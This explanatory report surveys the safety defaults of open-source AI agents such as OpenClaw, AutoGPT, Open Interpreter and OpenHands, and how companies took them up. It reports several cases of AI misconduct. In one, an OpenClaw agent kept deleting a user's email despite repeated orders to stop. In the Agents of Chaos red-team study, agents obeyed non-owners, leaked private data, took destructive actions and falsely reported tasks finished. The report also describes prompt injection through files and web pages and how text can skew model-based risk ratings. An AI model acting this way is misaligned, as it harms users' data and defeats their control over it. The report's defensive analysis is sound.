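# What happens to the safety defaults of open-source AI agents when AI companies take them up

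## Agent tools, their default settings and how a company takes up a project

An AI agent is a language model in a program that lets it take actions, such as running commands on a computer or sending email, over many steps. Some of the most widely used agents began as hobby projects whose authors published the code as open source, so anyone could read, copy and change it. The best known is OpenClaw, which the programmer Peter Steinberger started at home in Austria in November 2025. It runs on the user's own computer and takes requests through chat apps such as WhatsApp. In February 2026 Steinberger joined OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and other companies have since funded OpenClaw, repackaged it or built rivals to it.

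Agent tools come with default settings, which apply unless the user changes them. Safety defaults are the ones that limit or record what an agent does. Hobbyists writing agents for themselves tend to choose loose safety defaults. A company that takes up a project might tighten them because it has customers, legal risks and a reputation to consider, or loosen them further to make the product easier to use.

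### How an agent carries out a request

A language model only produces text. The program around it, the harness, gives the model tools, carries out its actions and enforces limits. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness combines the user's request with its own instructions and a list of tools, and sends all of it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, which is a structured request for an action such as running a command. The harness carries out the call, adds the result to the text and queries the model again. A single request can take hundreds of these rounds. OpenClaw works in much the same way. Its *Agent loop* lists the stages as intake, context assembly, model inference, tool execution, streaming and persistence, when the harness saves what happened.

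Suppose a user sends the message "tidy my downloads folder". The model cannot see the folder, so its first tool call is a command to list the files. Before running the command, the harness checks the settings to determine whether the agent may run commands at all, whether this command is on the allowlist (a list of commands accepted in advance), and whether a person has to approve it. According to the *Exec approvals* page of OpenClaw's documentation, a command ordinarily runs only when the policy and the allowlist both permit it and any required approval has been given.

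If the command passes, it runs either on the host, the real computer with all the user's files on it, or in a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps the agent's commands away from the rest of the machine. The list of file names then goes back to the model, which proposes a command to create a folder for invoices, another to move the invoices into it, and perhaps one to delete forty old installers. Each command goes through the same check, and the loop ends when the model writes that the folder is tidy.

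A sandbox gives limited protection even for a job as small as tidying a folder. The agent needs access to the real folder, so the user has to share it with the sandbox, and a file deleted there is lost just as it would be without the sandbox. A sandbox also may not cover every tool. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox applies only to the command tool that Codex provides, and tools that a user adds from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits.

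The check before each command matters because a model does not reliably distinguish its user's words from other text. Suppose one of the downloaded PDFs contains an instruction for any AI that reads it to email the user's tax returns to a stranger. When the agent opens the file to see where it belongs, the harness adds the file's text to the prompt that holds the user's request, and the model may follow the instruction. This is prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly treats text in a web page, email or file as an instruction. *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* (Mijares Torres, 2026) reported security experts' warnings that OpenClaw had access to private data, could communicate with the outside world and took in untrusted content, a combination that one researcher named the "lethal trifecta". A better model may fall for such tricks less often, but a harness that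 cannot send email, or that asks a person first, gives some protection even when the model is fooled.

### Four kinds of default

The defaults of an agent fall into four kinds.

- Permissions are what the agent is able to reach or do: files, accounts, networks and commands. In the example, they decide whether the agent can open the downloads folder only or the whole disk, saved passwords included.
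- Confirmation is the matter of when the harness must stop and show an approval prompt, a request that a person has to answer before the action goes ahead. It may do so for every command, only for commands missing from the allowlist, or never. Some products use automatic review, in which a second model decides instead of a person.
- Isolation is the choice between the host and a sandbox.
- Logging is what remains afterwards. A full audit log of the tidying would give every file moved or deleted, who asked for the work and who approved it.

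None of these safeguards can replace the others. An agent that never asks for confirmation is a modest risk in a sandbox with one shared folder, but a serious one on a host with access to the user's email account. Confirmation does little after the user approves a command. OpenClaw's documentation describes approvals as a way to reduce accidental execution and warns that an approved command can still change files. Logging prevents nothing by itself, but without it a user may be unable to find out which files went missing or why.

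A request typed into the chat is not a default either, although it can look like one. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, reproduced an account by Summer Yue, an OpenClaw user. Yue had told the agent to suggest emails for deletion and do nothing until told to. This had worked on a small test inbox, but Yue's real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the harness shortens a long conversation to fit the model's limits. Compaction removed the instruction, and the agent began deleting mail. It continued despite repeated messages telling it to stop, until Yue ran to the computer. An approval rule in the harness does not depend on the model's memory of the conversation, so compaction would not have removed it.

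### Documented settings and effective defaults

A program's effective default is what it does on a fresh installation, with all its settings combined. This may differ from any one documented setting, so reading the documentation is not always enough to know what the program will do.

OpenClaw has two sets of rules for commands, a requested policy in its main configuration and a separate approvals policy on the machine where the commands run. According to the copy of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* that shipped with version 2026.6.9, the stricter policy applies, and if the approvals policy omits a field, OpenClaw uses the configuration's value. For example, if the configuration requires a prompt only for commands missing from the allowlist, but the machine's policy requires one for every command, the user sees a prompt for every command. By late November 2026, the documentation also listed exceptions,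 including certain sessions with full permissions, which skip the machine's approval check.

Some settings fall outside both sets of rules. According to OpenClaw's *Approvals*, permission to run commands without asking does not give an agent the tool for running them. An agent with the "messaging" profile lacks that tool, whatever its approval settings. A separate setting determines where commands run. Its "auto" value selects a sandbox if one is available and the host otherwise, so the same setting can isolate the agent on one computer but not on another. The sample policy in the November documentation can mislead because its general rule for commands is "deny", while the stated default for the host is to let commands run without an allowlist match.

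OpenClaw has a command that prints the requested policy, the machine's policy and the merged result. The documentation still tells users to verify access by running something, because the preview of an agent's tools does not guarantee that they will work. A test on a fresh installation of a known version is therefore better evidence of an effective default than documentation is. Defaults reported without a date or version are hard to compare with others.

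### What users do with the settings they get

Defaults would matter less if people adjusted their agents as they worked. The fullest evidence on OpenClaw's users comes from *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, September 2026). The researchers searched Reddit for OpenClaw's current and earlier names and collected 1.1 million posts and comments from 31 January to 26 April 2026. Screening left 187,479 first-person accounts of using the agent or trying to. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, labelled these accounts by the human value at stake, the part of the agent involved and whether the value was met, which left 73,093 posts for the main analysis. The researchers also read 240 excerpts closely.

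One group of posts concerned what the agent could access and who controlled that access. The value at stake, such as privacy or security, was met in 44.4% of these posts, compared with 54.6% of all posts. When these users wrote about risk, they mostly described access they had granted rather than damage they had suffered. They had set that access when they installed the agent, not during a task. Tasks that went well also tended to run within limits from the start. For example, one user had put OpenClaw on a rented server to keep it away from personal files.

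This finding about installation rests on roughly 40 of the excerpts, so it describes a pattern in what people wrote, not a measured rate. The study counts posts rather than users, and its early adopters may have written up their more striking experiences. The labels also have weaknesses, because the six human coders who checked 400 posts saw the model's labels while checking, and the researchers had used the same posts to develop the labelling scheme.

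In posts about what the agent could do on its own, Ma and colleagues found users giving it more access after installation; one was arranging a phone number and a debit card for theirs. If users generally expand access rather than reduce it, a narrow default at least makes them decide on each addition, instead of granting access before they have thought about it. The researchers recommend that agents ship with narrow access, though they add that nothing in their data shows a narrower default would have prevented an incident.

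They also found that people complained more about approval prompts than about limits set in advance or records read afterwards, since only the prompts needed an answer in the middle of the work. People objected when the agent asked again about a step they had already authorised, or asked where they could not answer. One user ran OpenClaw on a machine with no screen, where the approval windows never appeared. Users have a reason to turn off a confirmation default that annoys them, and once they do, it matters little how strict the default was at installation.

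### OpenClaw and the move to OpenAI

OpenClaw's code history begins on 24 November 2025, under the name Warelay, a tool for relaying WhatsApp messages. Willison used that history to work out the later names: Clawdis in December, Clawdbot in early January 2026, Moltbot on 27 January and OpenClaw on 30 January. The "Clawd" names were a pun on Claude, the model made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic. Steinberger wrote on the OpenClaw site that Anthropic's legal team had "politely asked us to reconsider".

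According to the same post, the project had over 100,000 stars on GitHub, the site that hosts its code, and drew 2 million visitors in one week. Stars are bookmarks, so they measure attention better than use. The project had 196,000 stars and 600 code contributors by mid-February, and more than 370,000 stars by August. Fortune (2026) reported that Steinberger was losing up to $10,000 a month on the project and that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had approached him personally.

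Steinberger chose OpenAI, and in his mid-February post announcing the move he called OpenClaw a "playground project" and wrote that he did not want to turn it into a large company. He next wanted to build an agent that "even my mum can use", which he believed would need much more thought about safety. OpenClaw would go to a foundation and "stay open and independent". OpenAI already sponsored the project and had made commitments that would let him keep working on it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to keep supporting OpenClaw in the foundation. He also expected Steinberger's work on personal agents to become a core part of OpenAI's own products, according to The Decoder's *OpenClaw developer Peter Steinberger joins OpenAI to build AI agents*.

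By July 2026 the foundation was a registered American non-profit with a full-time staff. In its announcement on the OpenClaw site, it committed to keeping the code under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell copies. According to the announcement, OpenAI was a major donor, gave the project access to models, and had set up a team named Claw Labs under Steinberger to work on shared improvements. The foundation may be legally independent, but Steinberger, who still made OpenClaw's technical decisions and had the most say over its defaults, by then worked for OpenAI, which has its own products to sell.

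### Five ways to take up a project

OpenAI hired OpenClaw's developer and did not buy the code, but some reports blurred the distinction. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI hires the developer behind OpenClaw* described the company as "(sort of)" acquiring the project. This matters because a company's control over the defaults depends on how it takes a project up.

A company that hires a project's author gains that person's skill and time but no right to change the original software, although an author who still runs the project, as Steinberger does, can change it. Companies can also fund a project with money, computing or staff. Watt (2026) announced in *Red Hat sponsors the OpenClaw Foundation to advance an open future* that Red Hat, which sells open-source software to businesses, had become a sponsor of the foundation in September. The Chinese company Tencent has supplied full-time maintainers. Funders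 can pay for work they care about, including security, but the project decides what to release. Buying a project would give a company the most control, because the owner of the name and the official code could change a default for everyone who installs the next version, but OpenClaw has no such corporate owner.

A company can also repackage the code. The chipmaker NVIDIA offers NemoClaw, which installs OpenClaw together with NVIDIA's own secure environment, and Microsoft built its Scout agents on OpenClaw's technology. Each company chooses the defaults of its own version, and people who install the original are unaffected unless the company also contributes its changes back, as Microsoft does with some of its work. Finally, a company can build a similar product. Anthropic moved in this direction in February 2026, when it let people direct its coding agent, Claude Code, from a phone and schedule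 tasks in a related product, Cowork. Willison compared both features with OpenClaw's main attractions. OpenAI later launched Dots, personal agents for its subscribers. A company that builds such a product chooses defaults for its own customers, and OpenClaw's defaults don't change.

Within a year, OpenAI hired OpenClaw's author, funded the project and built a similar product. Microsoft, Tencent, Red Hat and hundreds of volunteers also contributed to OpenClaw during that time. So when a default changed after February 2026, the date alone cannot show that OpenAI caused the change. Establishing the cause requires a code change, release note or statement that gives the reason.

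## Earlier open-source agents that became commercial products

Open-source agents were becoming commercial products before OpenClaw existed. AutoGPT and Open Interpreter appeared in 2023, and OpenHands, first called OpenDevin, followed in 2024. All three let a language model run code or commands, and all three projects later offered hosted or paid versions. AutoGPT and Open Interpreter asked the user before acting, and OpenHands kept its agent in a sandbox, which is evidence against the idea that hobby agents start with no safeguards.

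### AutoGPT: approval at every step

AutoGPT worked towards a user's task in a series of steps, and by default the user had to approve each one. Packt's *What is continuous mode?*, part of a book on the program, describes continuous mode as the setting that removes this requirement. Users had to turn it on by adding `--continuous` when they started the program.

AutoGPT's user guide marks continuous mode with a skull and says it is not recommended. The guide calls the mode "potentially dangerous" and warns that the agent may run forever or do things its user would not normally authorise. An early build of the documentation, from when the project was spelled Auto-GPT, has the same warning. A separate option lets users cap the number of steps the agent takes in this mode, which keeps it from running forever but does not prevent actions they would not normally authorise.

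AutoGPT also limited permissions. The agent could read and write files only in its own workspace folder unless the user changed the `RESTRICT_TO_WORKSPACE` setting. The guide advises against changing it unless AutoGPT is running in a sandbox, such as a virtual machine or a container created with Docker, a program that runs software in containers with their own file systems. Users had to choose a different command to start AutoGPT inside Docker. The program kept activity and error logs in a folder on the user's computer, along with each agent's saved state.

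The project's main product is now the AutoGPT Platform, which people can run on their own machines. A later version of AutoGPT's README, the introductory page for its code, also invited them to join a waiting list for a cloud-hosted beta and advertised the platform as a way to run "continuous AI agents". The word "continuous" had earlier appeared with a skull. Here it may only mean that agents keep running in the background, so it does not prove that the platform dropped approvals. Still, an agent cannot easily ask about every step while its user is away. The documentation still includes the guide to the original program, now labelled "classic", with the approval default and the warning unchanged.

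### Open Interpreter: from prompts to a borrowed sandbox

Open Interpreter turned plain-language requests into code and ran it on the user's computer. According to its original README, the program would ask the user for confirmation before running anything. Users could turn off these prompts by starting the program with `interpreter -y` or changing a setting.

Open Interpreter's isolation was weaker. Its safety page described Docker support as experimental and did not guarantee safety. The developers also counted the model's own training among their main protections, saying that GPT-4 would refuse to erase the whole disk. They acknowledged that this protection was less reliable in models run locally, some of which had little or no safety training. An optional safe mode could scan generated code for vulnerabilities and prevent it from running automatically, but Open Interpreter's *SAFE MODE*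 documentation lists it as off by default.

A user's test matches this account. In *open-interpreter*, Willison (2024) reports that in November 2024 the program wrote Python code, asked permission to run it and then ran it directly on the computer. Because the code was not isolated, the main safeguard was the user's judgement of each piece of code. That suited programmers better than the people the project hoped to reach, since someone who cannot read Python can approve a script without understanding much of what it will do. On Product Hunt's *Open Interpreter* page, the founder, Killian Lucas, described a "strong focus on non-programmers" and said the product should be an app that needed no terminal.

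By June 2026 the project had replaced its original program with a new one. GitPedia's *Openinterpreter*, which reproduces the project's README, describes the new program as a fork of OpenAI's Codex, a separately developed copy of its code. The new program runs commands in a sandbox on macOS, Linux and Windows, and keeps its settings and session records on the user's computer. Volunteers maintain the old Python version elsewhere.

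Users now have two controls, while the original had mainly one. An approval policy determines when the agent stops to ask for approval, and a sandbox mode determines whether it can only read files, can change those in the workspace, or has full access (Pozo Ramos, *Open Interpreter*, updated November 2026). The `--yolo` option removes both the prompts and the sandbox, and Pozo Ramos considers it fit only for throwaway environments. The old `-y` option removed only the prompts, but an ordinary installation had no sandbox.

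Codex's defaults give some indication of what a new Open Interpreter user gets. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* states that Codex starts with network access off and with a sandbox that typically limits it to the current workspace. As a fork, Open Interpreter can change these settings, so its defaults may differ. In this case, an independent project got its safeguards from code that an AI company, OpenAI, had published.

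The project also sells to the non-programmers Lucas had in mind. *Open Interpreter*, its listing on the software marketplace G2, describes a desktop app that works with Word, Excel, PDFs and browsers, and lists a free plan and a $20-a-month plan. Such an app is harder to isolate than a coding agent because it is meant to edit the documents its user would least like to lose.

### OpenHands: a sandbox first, prompts later

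*OpenHands* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) presented the software of the same name as a community project spanning universities and industry, inspired by a commercial AI software engineer called Devin. For each task session, the program started a Docker container and ran all the agent's actions there, including shell commands, Python code and web browsing. The user could mount a folder to make real files on the host available inside the container, but the agent could not access the rest of the machine. In a comparison with other agent software, the paper listed AutoGPT as having no built-in sandbox for code that the agent wrote.

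OpenHands seems to have let its agent act without asking for confirmation by default. *Security*, an undated file from the project's early code, told users to set `confirmation_mode = true` in their configuration to turn confirmation on. The program did keep a chronological record of the agent's actions, their results and the user's messages, so users could check afterwards what had happened.

The commercial version came from within the project. The 2024 paper already listed the company All Hands AI as an affiliation for Xingyao Wang, Robert Brennan and Graham Neubig, and the code was in that company's GitHub account. Its hosted product, OpenHands Cloud, runs agents in sandboxes that the company manages. According to OpenHands' *V0 overview*, which covers the first version of the software, only people running it on their own computers could choose the environment in which agents ran. They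 could choose to run agents without Docker, so the hosted product removed an option to turn isolation off.

The next version loosened the isolation default for developers. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (Wang, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a redesign of the components that developers use to build their own agents, and states the principle that "Sandboxing should be opt-in, not universal." In the paper's shortest example, the developer gives the agent a plain path to a project folder. This selects the local workspace, which runs commands on the host. Using a container instead takes a few more lines of code.

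The researchers' reasons were mostly about engineering. The first version ran the agent and its tools as two separate processes, and a crash in one while the other kept running could corrupt the session. Supporting people who wanted to run tools directly on their own machines had meant duplicating much of the code. The old design also fitted badly with the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, which assumes that an agent can reach local files and passwords.

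Wang and colleagues ran both versions side by side for 15 days and found that errors caused by the system fell from 78 to 30 per thousand conversations. The errors that disappeared came mostly from communication between separate parts of the hosted system. This supports running the agent and its tools together, but not removing the sandbox, because the new design can place both inside a single container. The researchers wrote that optional sandboxing keeps flexibility "without sacrificing safety", but that is true only for developers who choose the sandbox or add another protection.

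OpenHands' other products have different defaults in 2026. For people who run the full application themselves, OpenHands documents the Docker sandbox as the default and recommends it for most users. OpenHands' *Overview* labels the alternative, an ordinary process on the host, "unsafe, but fast". The command-line version, which the project redesigned with local use in mind, relies on confirmation. OpenHands' *Terminal (CLI)* says that it always asks by default, but that users can stop the prompts with `--always-approve` or have a model assess the risk first with `--llm-approve`. The developer xingyaoww (2025) proposed both options in November 2025 and specified that under `--llm-approve`, only high-risk actions would need a person's approval.

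The default for developers is less clear. One page of OpenHands' documentation lists confirmation of risky actions as the default policy. However, OpenHands' *Security & Action Confirmation* says that developers must configure both the policy and the program that rates the risks, and that configuring the program does not change when the agent asks for confirmation. A developer who copies the shortest example, which sets neither, may therefore not get the documented default.

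In OpenHands' standard method for rating risk, the model rates each action it proposes. OpenHands acknowledges that someone could manipulate the model or disguise a dangerous command. One of its own examples shows how easily text affects the rating. To demonstrate a high-risk action, it asks the agent to print "hello world" and mark this as high risk. Text hidden in a web page might similarly lower the rating of a harmful command. As a supplement, OpenHands offers fixed rules that look for known patterns, such as commands that delete whole folders, and do not depend on the model's judgement.

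The redesign improved logging. The new version adds each event to a log that later steps cannot alter, and OpenHands includes security decisions in that log. Compaction shortens the model's context but leaves the full log intact, so if an instruction dropped out of the context, as Yue's did in OpenClaw, the log would still show that the user had given it. In tests by Wang and colleagues, saving an event took a median of 0.2 milliseconds, so speed is no reason to leave logging off. However, the harness writes the log to disk only if the developer has set up storage, so keeping a lasting record is another choice left to the developer.

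### Isolation in place of confirmation

OpenHands' two approaches reflect a tradeoff between saving the user time and preventing harm, which other developers also make. If an agent can break only a temporary container, asking before every command slows the user down and prevents little harm. On a person's own computer, the same command might delete family photographs, so asking is more useful.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic use this reasoning in their coding agents. One approval policy in OpenAI's Codex lets the agent work freely inside the sandbox and requires it to ask only when it needs to go outside. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* presents the sandbox in Claude Code as a way to set limits in advance "instead of asking permission for each bash command" (bash is a program for running typed commands). Another reason to ask less often is that users who tire of prompts may approve them without reading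 them.

An agent is easier to isolate on a company's server. The server does not hold the user's personal files unless someone puts them there, and the company can run each agent in a separate container and delete the container afterwards. In OpenHands' first version, Wang and colleagues reported, one customer's agent could visit so many web pages that it used up shared resources and crashed other customers' agents. A hosted service therefore needs isolation to keep running, whatever its managers think about the safety of individual users. It does not need approval prompts to keep running, so a commercial version could show fewer of them than the hobby project and still expose its users' computers to less risk.

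These histories do not show what a frontier AI company would do with such a project. The people behind AutoGPT, Open Interpreter and OpenHands developed their own commercial versions, and none of them had a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users to connect to an agent. Open Interpreter's use of Codex is the closest link to a frontier company, but the independent project chose what to copy.

The trade also works less well for personal agents than for coding agents. Codex can start with its network access off because much programming needs only local files. The early OpenHands container had a web browser as well as the user's files, so a malicious page could in principle have tricked the agent into sending those files elsewhere without touching the rest of the host. An agent that answers email or buys things has to act on accounts outside its sandbox, and deleting the container afterwards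 doesn't undo a sent message or a payment. The case for asking the user before such actions is therefore as strong when the agent runs on a company's server as when it runs on a laptop.

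## OpenClaw's defaults before its creator joined OpenAI

In early 2026, an ordinary installation of OpenClaw strictly limited who could message the agent and which computers could connect to it. Once an accepted person sent a request, though, the agent could run commands on the user's own computer without asking. By default, OpenClaw apparently had neither the approval prompts of AutoGPT and Open Interpreter nor the sandbox of OpenHands.

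These settings are the baseline for judging what happened after Steinberger joined OpenAI in mid-February, but they were already changing. In January alone, the project tightened one important default and loosened another.

### Who could message the agent

Anyone who can message the agent may be able to direct a program with access to the user's files. At first, this could include strangers. OpenClaw's release notes, *clawdbot 2026.1.8* (2026), acknowledge that a bot without an allowlist "could be open to anyone" and that Telegram bots were especially easy to find.

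Version 2026.1.8 made pairing the default for direct messages on Telegram, WhatsApp, Signal, iMessage, Discord and Slack. Under pairing, an unknown sender receives a short code, and the agent ignores the message until the owner approves the request. To restore the old behaviour, owners had to set the policy to "open" and add a wildcard to their list of accepted senders. The same release limited slash commands, which control the program itself, to authorised senders. Huang (2026), in *OpenClaw Threat Model*, reviewed the code and found that pairing was still the default on 20 February. The codes expired after an hour, and each chat service allowed only three pending requests.

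According to OpenClaw's security documentation of 21 February, all direct messages went into one session by default, including those from different people the owner had approved through pairing. This let the owner move between devices without losing the conversation. Owners who approved several people had to change a setting to stop the agent from mixing up those people's conversations. Huang describes separate sessions as the default, but the project's documentation is better evidence because it names the setting and its default value.

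Shared channels were another gap. IMDA's *Case Study* (2026), guidance on OpenClaw from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, warned in May that an agent connected to a Slack channel might accept instructions from anyone there. The guidance describes later versions, but the February documentation already told owners to avoid open groups unless they fully trusted every member.

### Where the control service listened

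OpenClaw's control service, the gateway, connects the chat apps to the model and its tools. Someone who controls the gateway controls the agent, so it matters which computers can connect to it. By default the gateway listened only on the loopback address, which only programs on the same computer can reach. The February documentation, Huang's review of the code, and an advisory in GitLab's database on versions up to 2026.2.9 all give this default.

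Some users nevertheless reported that the gateway listened on every network interface by default, and internet scans seemed to support them. The security firm Censys counted more than 21,000 publicly exposed installations on 31 January, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenClaw's Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet*. Hunt.io's *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* identified 17,470, 98.6% of them on cloud or hosting infrastructure.

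The most likely explanation is that people had installed OpenClaw in different ways. OpenClaw's current security page describes a loopback default for regular installations but an exposed one for container images. A service inside a container has to accept outside connections to be of much use, because even the computer running the container counts as outside. On a rented server with an open port, such a gateway could be reachable from the internet even if its owner had never changed the network setting. Hunt.io concluded from the hosting figures that most of the installations were intentional, but people who chose to run OpenClaw on a server did not necessarily choose to expose its gateway. The container exception comes from later documentation, so the January images may have behaved differently.

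Owners could also undo the loopback default by accident. Many servers use a reverse proxy, which passes outside traffic to a local service and can make it look as if it came from the same computer. By 21 February the gateway refused proxied connections if its authentication was off and the owner had not listed the proxy as trusted.

The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* describes a flaw in the earliest versions that let a malicious web page take control of a gateway even when it was correctly set to loopback, which accepts only local connections. Version 2026.1.29 fixed the flaw. The claim that OpenClaw was open to the internet by default is still wrong for ordinary installations.

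### The settings for running commands

Three settings controlled the agent's commands. One chose where they ran: in the sandbox, on the computer running the gateway, or on a node, which is another device that the owner has paired with the gateway. Another setting decided what could run there:

- "Deny" refused every command.
- "Allowlist" accepted only commands on the owner's list.
- "Full" accepted everything.

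The last setting controlled when an approval prompt appeared. "Off" meant never, "always" meant for every command, and "on-miss" meant only for commands missing from the allowlist. With "allowlist" and "on-miss", an agent could immediately list the files in a folder if the owner had already accepted that command, but would need approval to delete them with an unlisted one. If a prompt was required but the approval app was unavailable, a fallback setting applied, which was "deny" by default according to OpenClaw's January documentation.

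The project loosened the second setting in January, while it was still named Clawdbot. The commit *fix: default exec security to allowlist* changed the default from "deny" to "allowlist" for the gateway's computer and for nodes, but left the sandbox at "deny". The new default gave the agent more freedom, but it also made approval prompts useful, because under "deny" OpenClaw refused commands outright and the owner had nothing to approve.

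The developer changed the default in both the main configuration and the machine's approvals policy. Since the stricter of the two applies, changing only one would have left commands blocked.

The online copy of the commit has no date. OpenClaw's line-by-line history of its approvals documentation shows that developers wrote the first lines on 18 January and replaced the Clawdbot folder name on 30 January. The commit edits the approvals code and still uses the Clawdbot name, so it almost certainly falls between those dates, and probably before 27 January, when the project became Moltbot. Either way, it came about two weeks or more before Steinberger announced the move to OpenAI.

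The new default may not have applied to every node. A February advisory in OSV, a database of open-source vulnerabilities, gives "deny" as the default for Macs acting as nodes, while the project's documentation gives "allowlist" for nodes in general. Either a Mac app or a program without a graphical interface could run a node, and the two may have had different defaults.

### What a fresh installation did

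Someone reading these settings in February would have expected the agent's commands to run in a sandbox, or at least to need approval if they ran anywhere else. On an ordinary installation neither was true, because of how the settings combined:

1. The default place for running commands was the sandbox.
2. The sandbox itself was off by default.
3. With no sandbox available, OpenClaw ran the command on the gateway's computer instead.
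4. OpenClaw checked approvals only if the owner had explicitly chosen the gateway's computer or a node. The setting still read "sandbox", so no prompt appeared.

The February security documentation states that commands on the host needed no approval unless the owner selected the gateway as the place to run them and configured approvals. OpenClaw's sandboxing page of 31 January had already said that the sandbox was optional and that tools ran on the host without it. The code in the January commit is consistent with this, since it looks up the approvals policy for gateway and node commands. The "deny" that the documentation listed for the sandbox evidently did not stop commands on the host.

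OpenClaw's later page on running commands confirms the old behaviour. A command that an owner explicitly sends to a missing sandbox now fails "instead of silently running on the gateway host".

The January change to "allowlist" therefore did little for owners who left the other settings alone. If one of them asked the agent to tidy a downloads folder, it could delete forty installers without showing a prompt. In April, OpenClaw's documentation presented no-prompt mode as the new default for the host, but many users had probably been running their agents that way for months. This conclusion is based on documentation and code, not on a test of a fresh installation.

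The project's developers knew about the mismatch. OpenClaw had a security audit, a command that checked for risky settings only when owners ran it. By 21 February, the audit included a check for this combination, but it rated the problem a warning, which is less severe than critical, and could not fix it automatically.

The same documentation advised owners to start with "the smallest access that still works" and widen it as they gained confidence. It included a strict configuration that refused all commands and removed the agent's file and automation tools, but owners had to copy it in themselves. Without it, the agent had much more access than the documentation recommended starting with. The documentation also recommended blocking the built-in tools for changing the gateway's configuration and for scheduling jobs that continued after a conversation ended, for any agent that handled untrusted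 content.

OpenClaw's strict defaults governed who could talk to the agent because, according to its documentation, most failures happened when someone messaged the bot and it did what they asked. Limits on the agent's actions came second. Pairing deals well with a stranger on Telegram, but the same documentation page acknowledges that prompt injection can also arrive in a web page or email, even when only the owner can message the agent. The page lists approvals and sandboxing among the protections that work even if the model is fooled, but neither was in effect on a fresh installation.

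*Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) argues that agents of this kind are "insecure by default" because they combine untrusted content, unsupervised actions, add-ons and access to the user's system. It proposes a design framework and does not test OpenClaw's settings.

### What the agent recorded

OpenClaw saved a transcript of each session on the user's disk so that it could continue conversations later. Huang describes the transcripts as full conversation histories that stayed there indefinitely unless the owner arranged to rotate them. By default, OpenClaw hid passwords and other sensitive values in logs, and the security audit warned owners who had turned this redaction off.

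The transcripts recorded a lot, but they were not a dependable audit log. Any program with access to the user's files could read them, as Clawdbot's January documentation had warned. Huang also found nothing to protect the logs from tampering. Since the agent's commands ran with the user's permissions, an agent compromised by a prompt injection could presumably have altered the record of its actions. The transcripts also couldn't show who had approved a command if OpenClaw had run it without requesting approval.

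IMDA adds that OpenClaw's logs went by default to a temporary folder that the computer clears at each restart. IMDA probably means the program's running log, because the session transcripts were stored in the user's home folder, according to the February documentation. After a restart, the owner could still read the conversation but might have lost the technical record of any gateway faults.

### "Agents of Chaos" and Steinberger's reply

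The best-known test of OpenClaw from this period began on 2 February. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six agents with email accounts, file storage and access to the chat service Discord. Four used Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, and two used Anthropic's Claude Opus. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents, and many tried to make them fail.

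The paper describes eleven cases in detail. Agents obeyed people who did not own them, disclosed private information and took destructive actions on their own systems. Several reported that they had finished a task when the machine's state showed they had not.

In one case, a researcher who did not own an agent named Ash asked it to keep a secret, and later to delete the email that contained the secret. Ash had no tool for deleting email and eventually proposed resetting its whole email account. It asked for confirmation, and the researcher approved twice. The reset locked Ash out of the mailbox, and nobody had properly checked that the secret was gone. Ash asked before taking a drastic step, but it asked the researcher, when only the owner should have been able to approve it.

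Some attacks failed. One agent, for example, refused to help fake the sender of an email. Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that serious failures could happen under realistic conditions, and they did not estimate how often.

Steinberger objected to the study in *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, an OpenClaw post with figures from the end of April. He wrote that the researchers had run OpenClaw with administrator rights, broad access to commands, guardrails disabled and no sandbox, and presented the results "as if this is what users get out of the box". He added that OpenClaw is for one trusted person per agent, and that anyone who shares an agent also shares its access to tools.

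The defaults then in force support only part of this reply.

| Setting | In the study | On an ordinary installation in early February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could give instructions | Owners and other people, through shared Discord servers and email | For direct messages, only senders whom the owner had approved |
| Administrator rights | Yes, for some agents | Only the rights of the account that installed OpenClaw |
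| Running commands | No restrictions | No approval prompts, because of how the settings combined |
| Isolation | A separate virtual machine for each agent | None; commands ran on the user's computer |
| The agent's own instruction files | The agent could edit them | The agent could edit them |

Steinberger is right about the first two rows. The researchers let many people talk to each agent, which pairing is meant to prevent, and administrator rights can turn a small mistake into a large one. The 21 February documentation also advises against sharing one gateway among people who do not trust each other, although that page dates from the end of the study.

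The complaint about sandboxing is much weaker. OpenClaw's own sandbox was off by default, and the researchers' virtual machines kept the agents away from anyone's personal files, which an ordinary installation did not. Users also got similarly broad access to commands. Someone who installed OpenClaw on a laptop in early February had fewer outsiders to worry about than the researchers did, but much more to lose if the agent ran the wrong command.

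The first version of the paper listed the unrestricted commands and administrator rights among the researchers' own choices. In a later version, Shapira and colleagues added that these choices were "in contrast to the default settings" and that they had not followed OpenClaw's security recommendations. This addition slightly overstates how much their setup differed from the defaults. It covers the agents' ability to edit their own instructions, which the same paper describes as a standard OpenClaw feature. It also implies that commands were more restricted by default than the project's documentation shows.

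Pairing would normally have kept a stranger out of a private OpenClaw agent in February, so the study is poor evidence of what a stranger could do to one. It is better evidence of what could happen once a harmful instruction got through, from an approved contact or a web page. The researchers also upgraded OpenClaw on 10 February, partway through the study, so the failures don't all come from the same version.

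### Weaknesses that users and developers reported

Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026), in *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email, ...*, studied problems outside the laboratory. They collected more than 25,000 Reddit posts from January to July 2026. Two language models picked out 1,218 candidates, and human reviewers narrowed these to 162 posts about concrete security concerns. They also kept 180 of the 358 security-labelled issues in OpenClaw's GitHub repository. They sorted the problems using a standard catalogue of software weaknesses and counted 521 instances of 59 types.

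Access problems, such as weak authentication and overly broad permissions, made up 35.3% of the instances. Exposure of sensitive data accounted for 18.4%, and unsafe handling of untrusted input, including prompt injection, for 16.7%. Missing logs, alerts and approvals accounted for only 3.5%, perhaps partly because people notice a leaked password more easily than a missing log.

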